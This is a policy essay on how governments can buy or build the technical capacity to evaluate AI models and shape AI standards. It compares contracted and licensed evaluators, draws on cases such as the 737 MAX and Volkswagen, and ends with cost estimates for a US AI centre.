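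The centres depend on government money, however, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A centre that told the NSA's director that a benchmark was flawed would be criticising part of the department that pays it. The proposal would therefore add a second opinion that is technically competent but not very independent.

### Evaluators that developers or agencies hire

AI developers used to test their models only with their own staff, but they increasingly bring in outsiders such as METR and Apollo Research, two research groups that evaluate advanced models. In 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific, a small specialist consulting firm, to study whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons. Deloitte, which sells many other accounting and consulting services, bought Gryphon the following year.

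When a developer hires an evaluator, the developer usually sees the results first, controls much of what others learn and decides whether to release the model. Because the government isn't the client, the evaluation adds to public capacity only if officials can obtain and understand the findings. Officials may receive little of the evidence, since developers can redact it, as Anthropic did with an outside evaluator's evidence.

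A government can hire the same evaluators itself and receive the full report, but the contract doesn't give them access to a closed model. The EU's AI Office can demand access for experts the Commission appoints, while AISI would have to ask the developer. An evaluator may also hope to work for the developer later. A government can ask evaluators to declare any developers among their clients, but in a small field it may struggle to find a good evaluator without such clients.

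### Licensed private verifiers

A government can also let developers hire the outside experts but control who is allowed to do the work. Hadfield and Clark (2023) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The idea goes back to their 2020 paper, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

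Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems at once. Governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements. Industry standards bodies can write such requirements, but in doing so they settle questions that voters should have a say in, such as what counts as bias. The proposal divides the work like this:

1. The government sets the outcome, either as a number, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle.
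2. Private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each AI company must hire a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and switch later.
4. The government keeps auditing the regulators and can suspend or revoke a licence.

In one example, the outcome is high confidence that a model doesn't help terrorists make biological weapons. A group of experts at the licensing agency would decide what "high confidence" means, assess the firms that apply and gradually make the requirements more specific. A single private regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a developer could meet every country's requirements with one set of tests while each country kept its own goals.

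The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, because the licence guarantees their quality. This works if the government can observe the outcome. Suppose cars under one regulator crash once every million miles and cars under another crash twice. After 100 million miles each, the first will have had about 100 crashes and the second about 200, and the government will easily see the difference. Now suppose one regulator's clients together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 2% chance. After five years, the chance of a clean record is 95% for the first and 90% for the second. Both will probably have clean records, so the government won't be able to tell which is safer, and the cheaper one will have won more customers.

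For rare disasters, the licensing agency therefore has to judge the private regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise that governments hoped to buy. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments need technical expertise to evaluate licence holders. Their main claim is that public employees lack the incentives and support to invent new regulatory technology. That could be true even if a government had enough experts to judge other people's inventions.

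Several American legislators took up the idea. The most detailed version is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives in July with Democratic and Republican co-sponsors. It would require each developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" (IVO). At least every six months, the IVO would report on whether the developer's safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill defines the risk as acceptable if the model's benefits outweigh it.

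The report would go to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check the findings, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky. The IVO could keep its licence if it had pointed out the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

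An earlier draft gave the licensing job to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The bill also makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Few firms would probably enter the market without this protection, but victims could rarely hold a careless IVO to account, which makes the licensing agency more important. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee, so the bill faces the same January deadline as those on CAISSI.

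In July, Illinois required major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California's SB 813, signed on 9 September, sets up a voluntary scheme. The state's Government Operations Agency has until the start of 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from auditing compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while a software industry association feared a separate Californian regime.

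SB 813 became much weaker in the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces an early version, under which courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The bill stalled in 2025, and its supporters planned to change this legal protection, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. A later version would have had a state commission write the assessment standards. The final law contains neither provision. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is merely relevant evidence in a lawsuit. Victims are therefore less likely to lose a case because of a lax certificate, but developers also have less reason to pay for an audit.

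| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the results | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC | The government | The sponsoring agency chooses the operator | The agency | The government |
| Evaluator under government contract | The government | The agency | The agency | The agency, if it has legal powers |
| Evaluator that a developer hires | The developer | The developer | The developer, and others as far as it agrees | The developer |
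| IVO under the FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The developer | The developer, among licence holders | The developer and the Under Secretary; the public gets a redacted version | The Commerce Department and the courts |
| IVO under SB 813 | Usually the assessed company | The company | The company; the state receives yearly reports on the IVO's methods | The company; a court may consider the audit |

### Why a buyer needs experts of its own

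Whichever arrangement a government chooses, someone on its side has to recognise poor work. The argument that contracting requires in-house experts has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A government hires outside experts because it lacks their skills or doesn't have enough people with them.
2. The experts' interests partly differ from the government's. For example, they want to finish on time and win the next contract.
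3. When interests differ, a buyer can control a supplier only if it can tell good work from bad.
4. Telling good AI evaluations from bad ones takes some of the skill needed to carry them out.
5. A government without experts of its own therefore can't control the experts it hires.

Premise 2 is weaker for a non-profit with a public mission than for a consulting firm, but a non-profit also needs funding. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4. A report on a badly set-up test can look as professional as a report on a good one. But checking a test is often easier than running one, and an agency can make the checking easier.

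For example, an agency could hide ten flaws in a model and give it to firms that apply for a licence. Suppose a careful firm has an 80% chance of finding each flaw and a careless one has a 30% chance. If the agency accepts any firm that finds at least six, it will accept the careful firm about 97% of the time and the careless one about 5% of the time. The agency can be worse at finding flaws than the firms are, but it needs a few people who can plant realistic flaws and replace them before the answers leak. This is a reason to have a small, capable team, but not a reason for every government to have an institute as large as AISI.

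### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lost control of delegated work even though it had in-house experts. Under a programme that Congress required, it leaves part of certification to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains. Boeing paid its own employees, known as authorised representatives, to do this work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA was responsible for the final approval.

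Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused a software system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Transportation Committee (2020) blamed repeated and serious failures by Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic majority staff prepared the final report, but the reform law that followed had bipartisan support.

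Some of the findings concern information that never reached the FAA, so its engineers could not have assessed it, however skilled they were. The House Transportation Committee's preliminary findings accused Boeing of concealing crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and called the representatives' conflicts of interest inherent. The final report documented several cases in which representatives did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one case from 2016, according to Business Jet Traveler, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing but did not tell the FAA.

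In-house skill is necessary for controlling a contractor, but the people who have it also need enough authority or independence for their conclusions to affect decisions. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). Hiring more experts wouldn't have solved this problem, because the agency already had people who could judge the work and had done so.

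Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes either. The FAA had used it in various forms for decades, during which flying became far safer.

The FRONTIER Act would do more to stop developers from hiding information than to stop the Commerce Secretary from overruling experts. An IVO would send its report straight to the government, so the developer couldn't keep it from officials. But the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary and could decide on an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement. A Secretary who wanted to protect an important American company might disregard a good technical assessment.

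### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat is an example of how changing auditors' incentives can make delegated checking work. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants.

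In one experiment, researchers assigned auditors to industrial plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

In the experiment, plants could no longer choose a lenient auditor, and auditors knew that someone might check their readings. These changes worked without making the auditors any more skilled. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order another assessment, much like the experiment's repeat measurements. However, developers would still choose and pay their IVOs. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but a company that dislikes a strict assessment can still hire someone else next time.

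A regulator could assign AI evaluators at random fairly easily, but repeating their measurements would be harder than remeasuring emissions from a chimney. A second evaluator would need access to the same version of the model, good test questions and enough computing power.

### Pay, speed and political survival

Supporters of outside bodies say these organisations can pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the cap that applies to most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An FFRDC can pay more than a federal agency, but only within its budget. The Software Engineering Institute's $130 million budget comes to about $186,000 for each of its 700 staff, and that has to cover computers and offices as well as salaries. A national AI laboratory that matched private pay would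 need either far fewer staff or a much larger budget.

The proposal also relies on research freedom to attract staff, noting that many senior researchers in industry have looked for university jobs despite far lower salaries. That freedom could help the laboratory recruit, but some of its recruits might come from CAISSI. If the best government evaluators moved there for higher pay, the Commerce Department would lose some of the people who were supposed to supervise its new contractor.

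Outside bodies can also work faster, mainly if they already exist. An FFRDC that takes 18 months to set up would miss more than one generation of models. Liu's proposal avoids most of that delay by using existing centres. A company with the right specialists can start while an agency is still recruiting.

The best reason to use research centres may be that they are harder for one administration to dismantle. An administration can't replace or reassign a university's employees as it can CAISI's, and an FFRDC agreement can run for five years, longer than a presidential term. But a centre still needs money from Congress and tasks from its sponsor. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory had existed for more than 80 years when it laid off about 530 people in February 2024 because of uncertainty over NASA's budget.

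Licensed IVOs avoid this weakness because developers pay them. A hostile administration could still refuse to license strict IVOs or stop enforcing developers' duty to hire them.

### How much skill the government has to keep

An FFRDC needs a sponsor that can set good research goals. Experts in a study cited by the Federation of American Scientists thought the best sponsors decide what a laboratory should achieve and let it work out how. To do this, an agency needs a few senior scientists who follow the field and would notice if the laboratory drifted into work that mainly served its own interests. The same people have to judge every five years whether another operator would do better.

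For a single contract, the agency needs someone who can specify the test, check the set-up and repeat a sample of the results. It should also secure the right to keep the test and its data, so that next year's staff can use them with a different supplier. If a developer hires the evaluator, officials need at least enough skill to notice when the report omits something, such as a test of the system without its safeguards, and to ask for it.

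Licensing probably demands the most of government. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of an IVO's plan is adequate, and revoke the IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Expert panels could advise on this, but someone would have to choose the experts and settle their disagreements. Virginia seems to have recognised the difficulty. Before creating any licences, its General Assembly passed *Chapter 426*, which asked a legislative commission to study whether a state agency could manage such a scheme.

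SB 813 tells California's Government Operations Agency to set up working groups on standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. By 2028, the agency will need staff who can tell whether these engineers are describing a real technical limit or asking for an easier test. Without such staff, the companies could end up writing much of the standard for their own auditors.

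## Does public capacity decide who shapes AI standards?

California's fear that AI companies will write the standard for their own auditors is one case of a general argument, which supporters of public testing institutes often use to justify the expense:

1. Whoever can measure a technology sets the terms in which requirements for it are written.
2. A government without its own experts has to take measures and drafts from firms, or from committees where firms predominate.
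3. Rules drafted that way tend to favour the people who drafted them.
4. Public technical capacity therefore decides whether public or private actors shape AI standards.

An actor shapes a standard if the text would have been different had that actor wanted something else. An official who writes none of the text but can reject it may therefore shape the standard more than the engineer who drafted it.

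### Where the argument comes from

The idea that regulated companies end up controlling their regulators is much older than AI policy. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and have it designed for their own benefit, because a few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule while each consumer loses only a little. In Laffont and Tirole's 1991 model of this "regulatory capture", a firm knows its own costs better than the regulator does, and profits as long as the regulator stays ignorant or silent. Nolan McCarty's *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2013) comes closest to the present argument. McCarty argued that an agency with little expertise in a complex field depends on firms for information, so its policies lean towards what those firms want.

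*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage and Bryson, 2016) listed the competence of government agencies among the things AI policy needed to improve. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) turned this concern into a programme in which governments would measure AI systems repeatedly so that officials notice changes. The paper suggested starting with small pilots, such as a competition to find flaws in widely used image recognition systems or a national record of harm caused by AI. It said governments could pay outsiders for some of the work but should set the goals themselves and keep the core data and tools.

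Under the proposal, governments would test products that any customer could buy and would not ask for privileged access to companies' internal work. AISI later went well beyond that by testing unreleased models.

Whittlestone and Clark also applied the argument to standards. The EU had just proposed the AI Act, with its checks on high-risk systems, and they warned that industry might capture the standards for those checks and "mark their own work" unless governments actively took part. If governments ignored the paper's proposal, they predicted, companies would exploit the lack of measurement, policymakers would be caught by surprise and legislate hastily, and the private sector would fund measurement schemes that served narrow commercial interests.

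American agencies were unprepared for Mythos in 2026, which fits the paper's prediction that governments would be surprised. But it's hard to give the paper full credit, because governments partly followed its advice from 2023 onwards and were surprised anyway. Clark's employer, Anthropic, also chose who received Mythos.

### Whether measuring sets the terms

Whoever chooses how to measure AI models can decide which ones a rule covers, even if its wording stays the same. Suppose a law placed extra duties on any model less than six months behind the best one available. The law would cover DeepSeek's V4 Pro if it relied on DeepSeek's own figures, which place the model two months behind, but not if it relied on CAISI's tests, which place it eight months behind.

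No single organisation shapes AI standards just by being able to test systems, because several can measure the same thing and they borrow from one another. CAISI and AISI both used ExploitBench, which came from a university. Developers usually test their own systems first and have the fullest access to them.

Legislators can also set rules without measuring much, as the EU did with its computing threshold for systemic risk. In Britain, AISI measures models' hacking ability about as well as any public body, but no law contains a limit based on its tests.

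These examples are consistent with a weaker claim, that people who can't measure a technology have trouble challenging the terms others propose. An official who has never tested a model may not see why it matters whether a company reports one attempt per task or the best of five.

### Who sits on the committees

The claim that firms predominate on standards committees is hard to check for JTC 21, the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of its members. According to the European Commission, the committee's internal platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not where the expert works.

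The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public pages for members. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM. The report also counted members of three national committees, which matter because national delegations hold the votes.

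| Committee | Date of report | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | January 2025 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| French national AI committee | January 2025 | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| British national AI committee (89 members) | January 2025 | More than half | About 20% | 2 people |
| Dutch national AI committee (52 members) | January 2025 | 30 people | Not given | Not given |
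| ISO committees in general, not only AI | 2004 | About half, including consultants | Less than 10% | 3% |

The Commission has given two different accounts of who sits on JTC 21. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority among more than 200 registered experts, and called this a natural feature of highly technical work. In February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half. The later figure came from a questionnaire that the committee had sent to its experts in March 2025.

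The membership may have changed a little between the two counts, but the categories could explain the whole difference. Many consultants might describe themselves as independent. If Corporate Europe Observatory had classed its 24 consultants that way, and the 29 people it placed in none of the groups above also came from outside industry, its own list would show a non-industry majority of 62%. It therefore matters who pays those consultants, but they don't have to disclose this publicly. The survey results remain on the committee's internal platform, so outsiders can't check them. In an April letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman was still asking whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring more openness.

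There is even less information about SC 42, the international AI committee. The most recent published breakdown that Corporate Europe Observatory could find was the 2004 study of ISO as a whole. In January 2025 a vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and several of its working groups had leaders from companies such as Fujitsu and NVIDIA. *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022), an interview published by ANSI, the American national standards body, gives a more favourable picture. It reports that thirty-five countries voted on a draft of the committee's standard on AI terms, and that academics, regulators and ethicists took part alongside engineers. It doesn't report how many participants came from each group, and a country's delegate may well be a company employee.

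SC 42's membership matters in Europe too. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists 11 AI documents that CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025, eight of them adopted from ISO and the IEC. SC 42 had published 44 standards and was developing 48 more in July 2026, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, ILNAS.

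### What a seat costs

EU law gives four organisations, which represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms, a right to take part in European standardisation. The workers' organisation, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes the system as "pay to play" in its presentation in CEN and CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026). Companies get a return on their investment because they need to comply with the standards to sell products. Unions get no such return, so before joining a committee ETUC asks whether it has the resources for several years of work.

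The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff working on all standards, from face masks to wind turbines, and about 14 to 17 experts on technical committees. The EU gives it an average of €366,000 a year for standards work. ETUC can comment and submit a formal opinion that voters see, but it cannot vote. To influence the vote, it would have to persuade the national bodies of CEN and CENELEC's 34 member countries. Even if it spent the whole grant on this, it would have less than €11,000 per country.

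A large company can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. An anonymous long-standing participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries voiced similar opinions at one meeting, and that "they all have the same line manager". A named former staff member of a European consumer organisation described similar experiences.

Attendance is also a poor measure of who does the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the subject closely and at most five write the standards. According to ETUC, the draft on risk management received more than 1,300 comments and the one on quality management more than 1,100. A working group that spent ten minutes on each of 1,300 comments would need about 27 eight-hour days, and a company can pay someone to attend all of them.

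Attempts to save time can favour the same people. CEN and CENELEC's technical boards wanted small groups of already active experts for the six most delayed drafts, and ETUC reported that some working group members had concerns about this. The boards also allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote after a successful public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC explained that if the vote was skipped, comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version of the standard.

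International meetings are even harder to attend. ETUC and its partners have no automatic right to join ISO committees, and none of the contributors to its AI newsletter could attend SC 42's meeting in Sydney in October 2025.

A public authority can afford to take part in JTC 21 more easily than a trade union can, and the Commission has repeatedly urged national authorities to send people. But the authorities would have to spare staff who understand both AI and the law, and a finance ministry may see little point in paying for someone to attend 27 days of discussion about a document that a private body will own.

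### What the EU managed with few experts

The EU is also a counterexample to the argument. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, three years before it had an AI Office, and Parliament and the member states completed the law without a public institute that could test advanced models. They decided which practices to ban, which uses count as high-risk, who has to comply and how large the fines can be, none of which required a laboratory. Companies lobbied heavily on all of this, but elected politicians and governments made the decisions.

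The Commission could also reject what the committees wrote. About a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025. Later that year the Commission found that the cybersecurity draft could not yet support a presumption of conformity, and the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite, according to ETUC. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management. A small team of officials can therefore greatly influence a private draft if companies gain little from the draft without official approval.

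A government that can reject draft standards but can't write replacements delays its own rules with each rejection, and delay benefits many of the firms it wants to regulate. Commission officials told JTC 21's November 2025 meeting that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame for the delays to the standards. The Commission could legally have written its own specifications but was not planning to. With most standards unfinished, the EU postponed the duties on high-risk systems by up to 16 months.

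The EU's experience contradicts the claim that a government with few experts must accept what firms offer. The EU had enough expertise to recognise an unsuitable draft, but too little to do without the committees. The law also shows the politicians' lack of technical detail, since it left others to define an "appropriate level" of robustness.

### Whether drafters favour themselves

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-documented case of companies trying to get their preferred text into European law. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard at the international committee, SC 42, and was also the editor for the same subject at the European committee, JTC 21. An expert who worked on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act. The standard's definition of risk would have let a company weigh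 harm to people's rights against its own opportunities and profits. The dispute delayed work on the European standard by more than a year. Some participants suspected that the delay was deliberate, though nobody has shown this.

Companies that bring their own text to the drafting of a standard have an advantage, even without bad intentions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standardisation for a long time, said that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company can offer its internal policy, and the closer the final standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

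In this case the companies lost the main argument. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286, and the Commission gave that standard legal effect. The companies made a smaller gain when the national bodies agreed, by 21 votes to none with five abstentions, to start adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as an ordinary European standard. Firms can use ISO/IEC 42001, but it doesn't give them a presumption of conformity.

The broader evidence on who shapes international standards comes from *The New Global Rulers* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011), which surveyed European and American companies about their experience of standard-setting. European firms were generally more successful than American ones at influencing the product standards that ISO and the IEC write. American firms had enough technical skill and money, but the two sides were organised differently. Each European country had one recognised standards body, which passed on news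 of international proposals early and presented a single national position. The United States had hundreds of competing standards organisations, and its firms often heard about a proposal too late to change it.

The pattern was reversed in financial reporting, where American interests had the advantage. The United States had one central body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, while European arrangements were more fragmented. Büthe and Mattli concluded that success depends on how well domestic institutions fit the international ones. Expertise and resources are necessary, but they produce influence only when they reach the right committee in time.

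Timing complicates the argument that public capacity decides who shapes AI standards. A government could hire excellent evaluators and still have no effect on a standard if they published their findings after the committee had settled its definitions. Having an official follow drafts from the start would be cheap, and it may achieve more than a laboratory that examines the finished product.

AI may have weakened the advantage that Büthe and Mattli found in Europe. In the European system they describe, each country combines its interests into one position. A multinational that sits on several national committees can influence several countries' positions, whatever its nationality.

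Drafters also want different things. A small software company may want a short, precise standard, while a large one may prefer a flexible text that its lawyers can interpret. Hospitals and banks buy AI systems and would suffer if those systems failed. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, and the group agreed on its draft unanimously.

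A lenient standard does not prove that companies captured the committee that wrote it. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Companies may like that, but Coglianese and Lazer's theory predicts the same focus on processes wherever outcomes are hard to measure. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to show that a workable test existed and that the committee chose not to use it, which few outsiders could do without access to the minutes.

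### America's choice of private standards

US federal policy is to rely on private standards. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless that would be impractical or break another law. The Office of Management and Budget's Circular A-119, last revised in 2016, explains how to apply this rule. An agency that uses its own standard instead of a suitable private one has to report its reasons. The policy is meant to save public money, help companies sell the same product to government and private customers, and make use of expertise that agencies lack.

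The circular sets conditions on the private texts it accepts. A voluntary consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests, follow fair procedures and hear appeals. These conditions address some of the complaints about JTC 21, although a formally open committee can still cost too much to attend.

American policy counts strongly against the claim that capacity decides who shapes standards. NIST has some of the best measurement scientists in the world, yet the law still steers agencies towards private bodies. Politicians chose to favour private standards long before anyone tested a language model, and that preference would remain even if Congress doubled NIST's AI staff.

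Public expertise still affects how the policy works. Circular A-119 encourages federal employees to join private committees, where they can vote like other members. It also lets agencies reject private standards that are impractical, but this exception is of little use if nobody at the agency can judge whether a standard meets its needs.

Supporters of private standards often cite the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an open group of engineers, writes many of its protocols, the rules that let computers exchange data. It works by "rough consensus and running code", so a proposal has to work in practice as well as win support. In the 1980s the American government and several European ones had plenty of experts, yet they backed OSI, a rival set of protocols from the official international committees. OSI lost to TCP/IP, the set that the internet uses today.

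That history is a good reason not to let officials choose technologies. But the public contribution was large, since the US Defense Department had paid for developing TCP/IP and moved its own network to it in 1983. Internet protocols are also unusually easy to judge, because two computers either connect or they don't, and whoever adopts a bad protocol soon finds out. When an employer chooses software to rank job applicants, its errors harm the people it wrongly rejects, often without their knowing. The internet's engineers also did less well when the harm fell on other people. The original email protocol had no reliable way to check who had sent a message, which has helped spammers and fraudsters ever since.

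### When the public experts are wrong

Public experts can also serve the wrong interests. In 2006 NIST published a standard that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers on which encryption depends. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output and so read messages it was supposed to protect. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST advised people to stop using the method and later removed it from the standard.

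A private standard would not necessarily have been safer, since the method had also passed through private and international committees. But the case shows that public actors can have different aims. The NSA wanted to read foreign communications, while NIST's users wanted security. In 2014, an outside review advised NIST to employ more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

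NIST was weak in that case because it had less capacity than another part of the same government. Executive Order 14409 has created a similar imbalance in AI by having the NSA decide which models count as covered frontier models and giving NIST a smaller, advisory role. More public experts would help only if some of them worked for an agency with different interests, or if outsiders could examine the results. Outsiders found the flaw in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the method, but they can't examine the NSA's AI tests because those are classified.

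The American AI centre's silence since July 2026 raises a related concern that a government can use a strong institute it controls to promote domestic companies or avoid embarrassing them. Public capacity would then shape standards, but not necessarily in the public's interest.

### China, where the state directs and firms draft

In China, companies write much of the text of AI standards, but the state still largely controls what the standards are for. Ministries and the national standards administration set the work programme, approve national standards and can make them compulsory. State research institutes run many of the committees, and companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu supply experts and drafts. The opening pages of Chinese national standards name the organisations that drafted them, so China is more open than JTC 21 in this respect.

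China's rules for chatbots and other generative AI services show how the two sides fit together. In early 2024, the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued a technical document with basic safety requirements. Providers had to sample each source of training data before using it, and could not use it if more than 5% of the content was illegal or harmful. They also had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 or more had to be acceptable. China has since turned the document into a recommended national standard, which took effect in November 2025.

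These limits are much more precise than the AI Act's "appropriate level". But the first group of risks listed is content that the Communist Party considers politically dangerous, such as attempts to undermine the socialist system. Companies may have helped write the sampling procedure, but they did not choose this political goal. Their drafting probably influenced how expensive and practical the tests are.

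China's case therefore weakens the inference that firms which draft standards also decide what goes in them. A company is unlikely to get a self-serving clause past officials who can reject the standard, block its product and punish it in other ways. But the case doesn't show that legal power alone is enough, because China also has large public institutes with technical staff. Officials and companies may also often want the same thing. A standard that favours Chinese suppliers could satisfy both, and an outsider reading the text could not tell who had asked for it.

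China's plans would extend this system. Guidelines from 2024 called for more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026, including some on safety and governance, and for China to take part in more than 20 international ones. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The announcement doesn't settle how much of the drafting companies will do, but if earlier practice continues, they will do a lot of it, within limits the state has set.

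### How far the argument holds

China combines the ability to measure with the legal power to act, but the two were separate in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. In 2011 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, published road tests in which diesel cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides than in the laboratory. National authorities, which approved the cars, continued to rely on laboratory tests, and the Commission's scientists had no power to withdraw a car's approval.

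In the United States, a non-profit paid researchers at West Virginia University to run similar road tests, and in 2014 they found excessive emissions from two Volkswagen models. The California Air Resources Board repeated the work in its own laboratory and kept asking the company for explanations. The board and the federal environmental regulator then refused to approve the next year's diesel models. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised the official test and reduced emissions only while the test was running.

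California's agency could act on a discovery made by others because it had enough skill to confirm the finding, reject Volkswagen's excuses and justify a refusal that would cost the company sales. Europe had much the same scientific evidence earlier, but the people who held it could not make a similar threat.

AI standards follow roughly the same pattern. Legal power and political choice determine whether there is a binding rule, whom it covers and whether private bodies draft it. Technical capacity matters most after that, when someone has to decide which measure to use, where to set a limit and whether a draft would let a harmful product pass. Technical capacity is one condition among several, so "decides" in the original argument is too strong.

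More accurately, a government that has the power to reject a standard, and is willing to use it, can shape the standard only as far as its staff understand what the text would allow. This explains why a dozen Commission officials could change European drafts while AISI's much larger technical staff could not make a developer do anything. It is also consistent with Büthe and Mattli's finding, because even officials who understand a draft perfectly have to read it early enough to influence it.

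The unfinished European standard on accuracy and robustness will be harder for officials to assess than EN 18286 was. EN 18286 covers quality management, and officials could compare it with the law largely by reading both. To judge a minimum level of robustness for hiring software, they would need to know how existing products perform and how many wrongly rejected applicants each possible minimum would permit. If the Commission has to ask vendors for those figures, the vendors will strongly influence the minimum, even though the Commission makes the final decision.

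## What building capacity would cost and require

The Commission would have to employ people to produce its own figures on hiring software. The most detailed public estimate of what such work costs is IFP's, for the American centre, CAISSI. In 2026, when the centre had about $15 million a year, IFP calculated that a limited version would need $26 million a year and a fully equipped one $84 million.

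### The American estimate

IFP divided the centre's tasks into four areas and priced each one for the fully equipped version:

- bringing AI experts into government, $3.5 million
- developing evaluations and standards, $24.6 million
- monitoring the field and running evaluations, $13.7 million
- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, $10.2 million

Together these cost $52 million. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the 2025 federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits, offices and other running costs, which comes to about $350,000 per post. If all of the $52 million went to staff, it would cover about 149 posts.

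IFP then added support staff and 10% for overhead, plus a further 10% for contracts and 8% for computing. Working backwards from $84 million gives about $12.7 million for support staff, which pays for 36 posts.

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Four areas of work (149 posts) | $52.0 million |
| Leadership, operations and support (36 posts, inferred) | $12.7 million |
| Overhead, 10% of the above | $6.5 million |
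| Contracts and grants, 10% of the subtotal of $71.2 million | $7.1 million |
| Computing, 8% of the same subtotal | $5.7 million |
| Total | $84.0 million |

The stated ratio of one support post to every six to ten technical posts would give at most 25 support posts and a total cost of about $79 million. The small difference from IFP's figures may be because IFP applied the ratio to several support teams separately.

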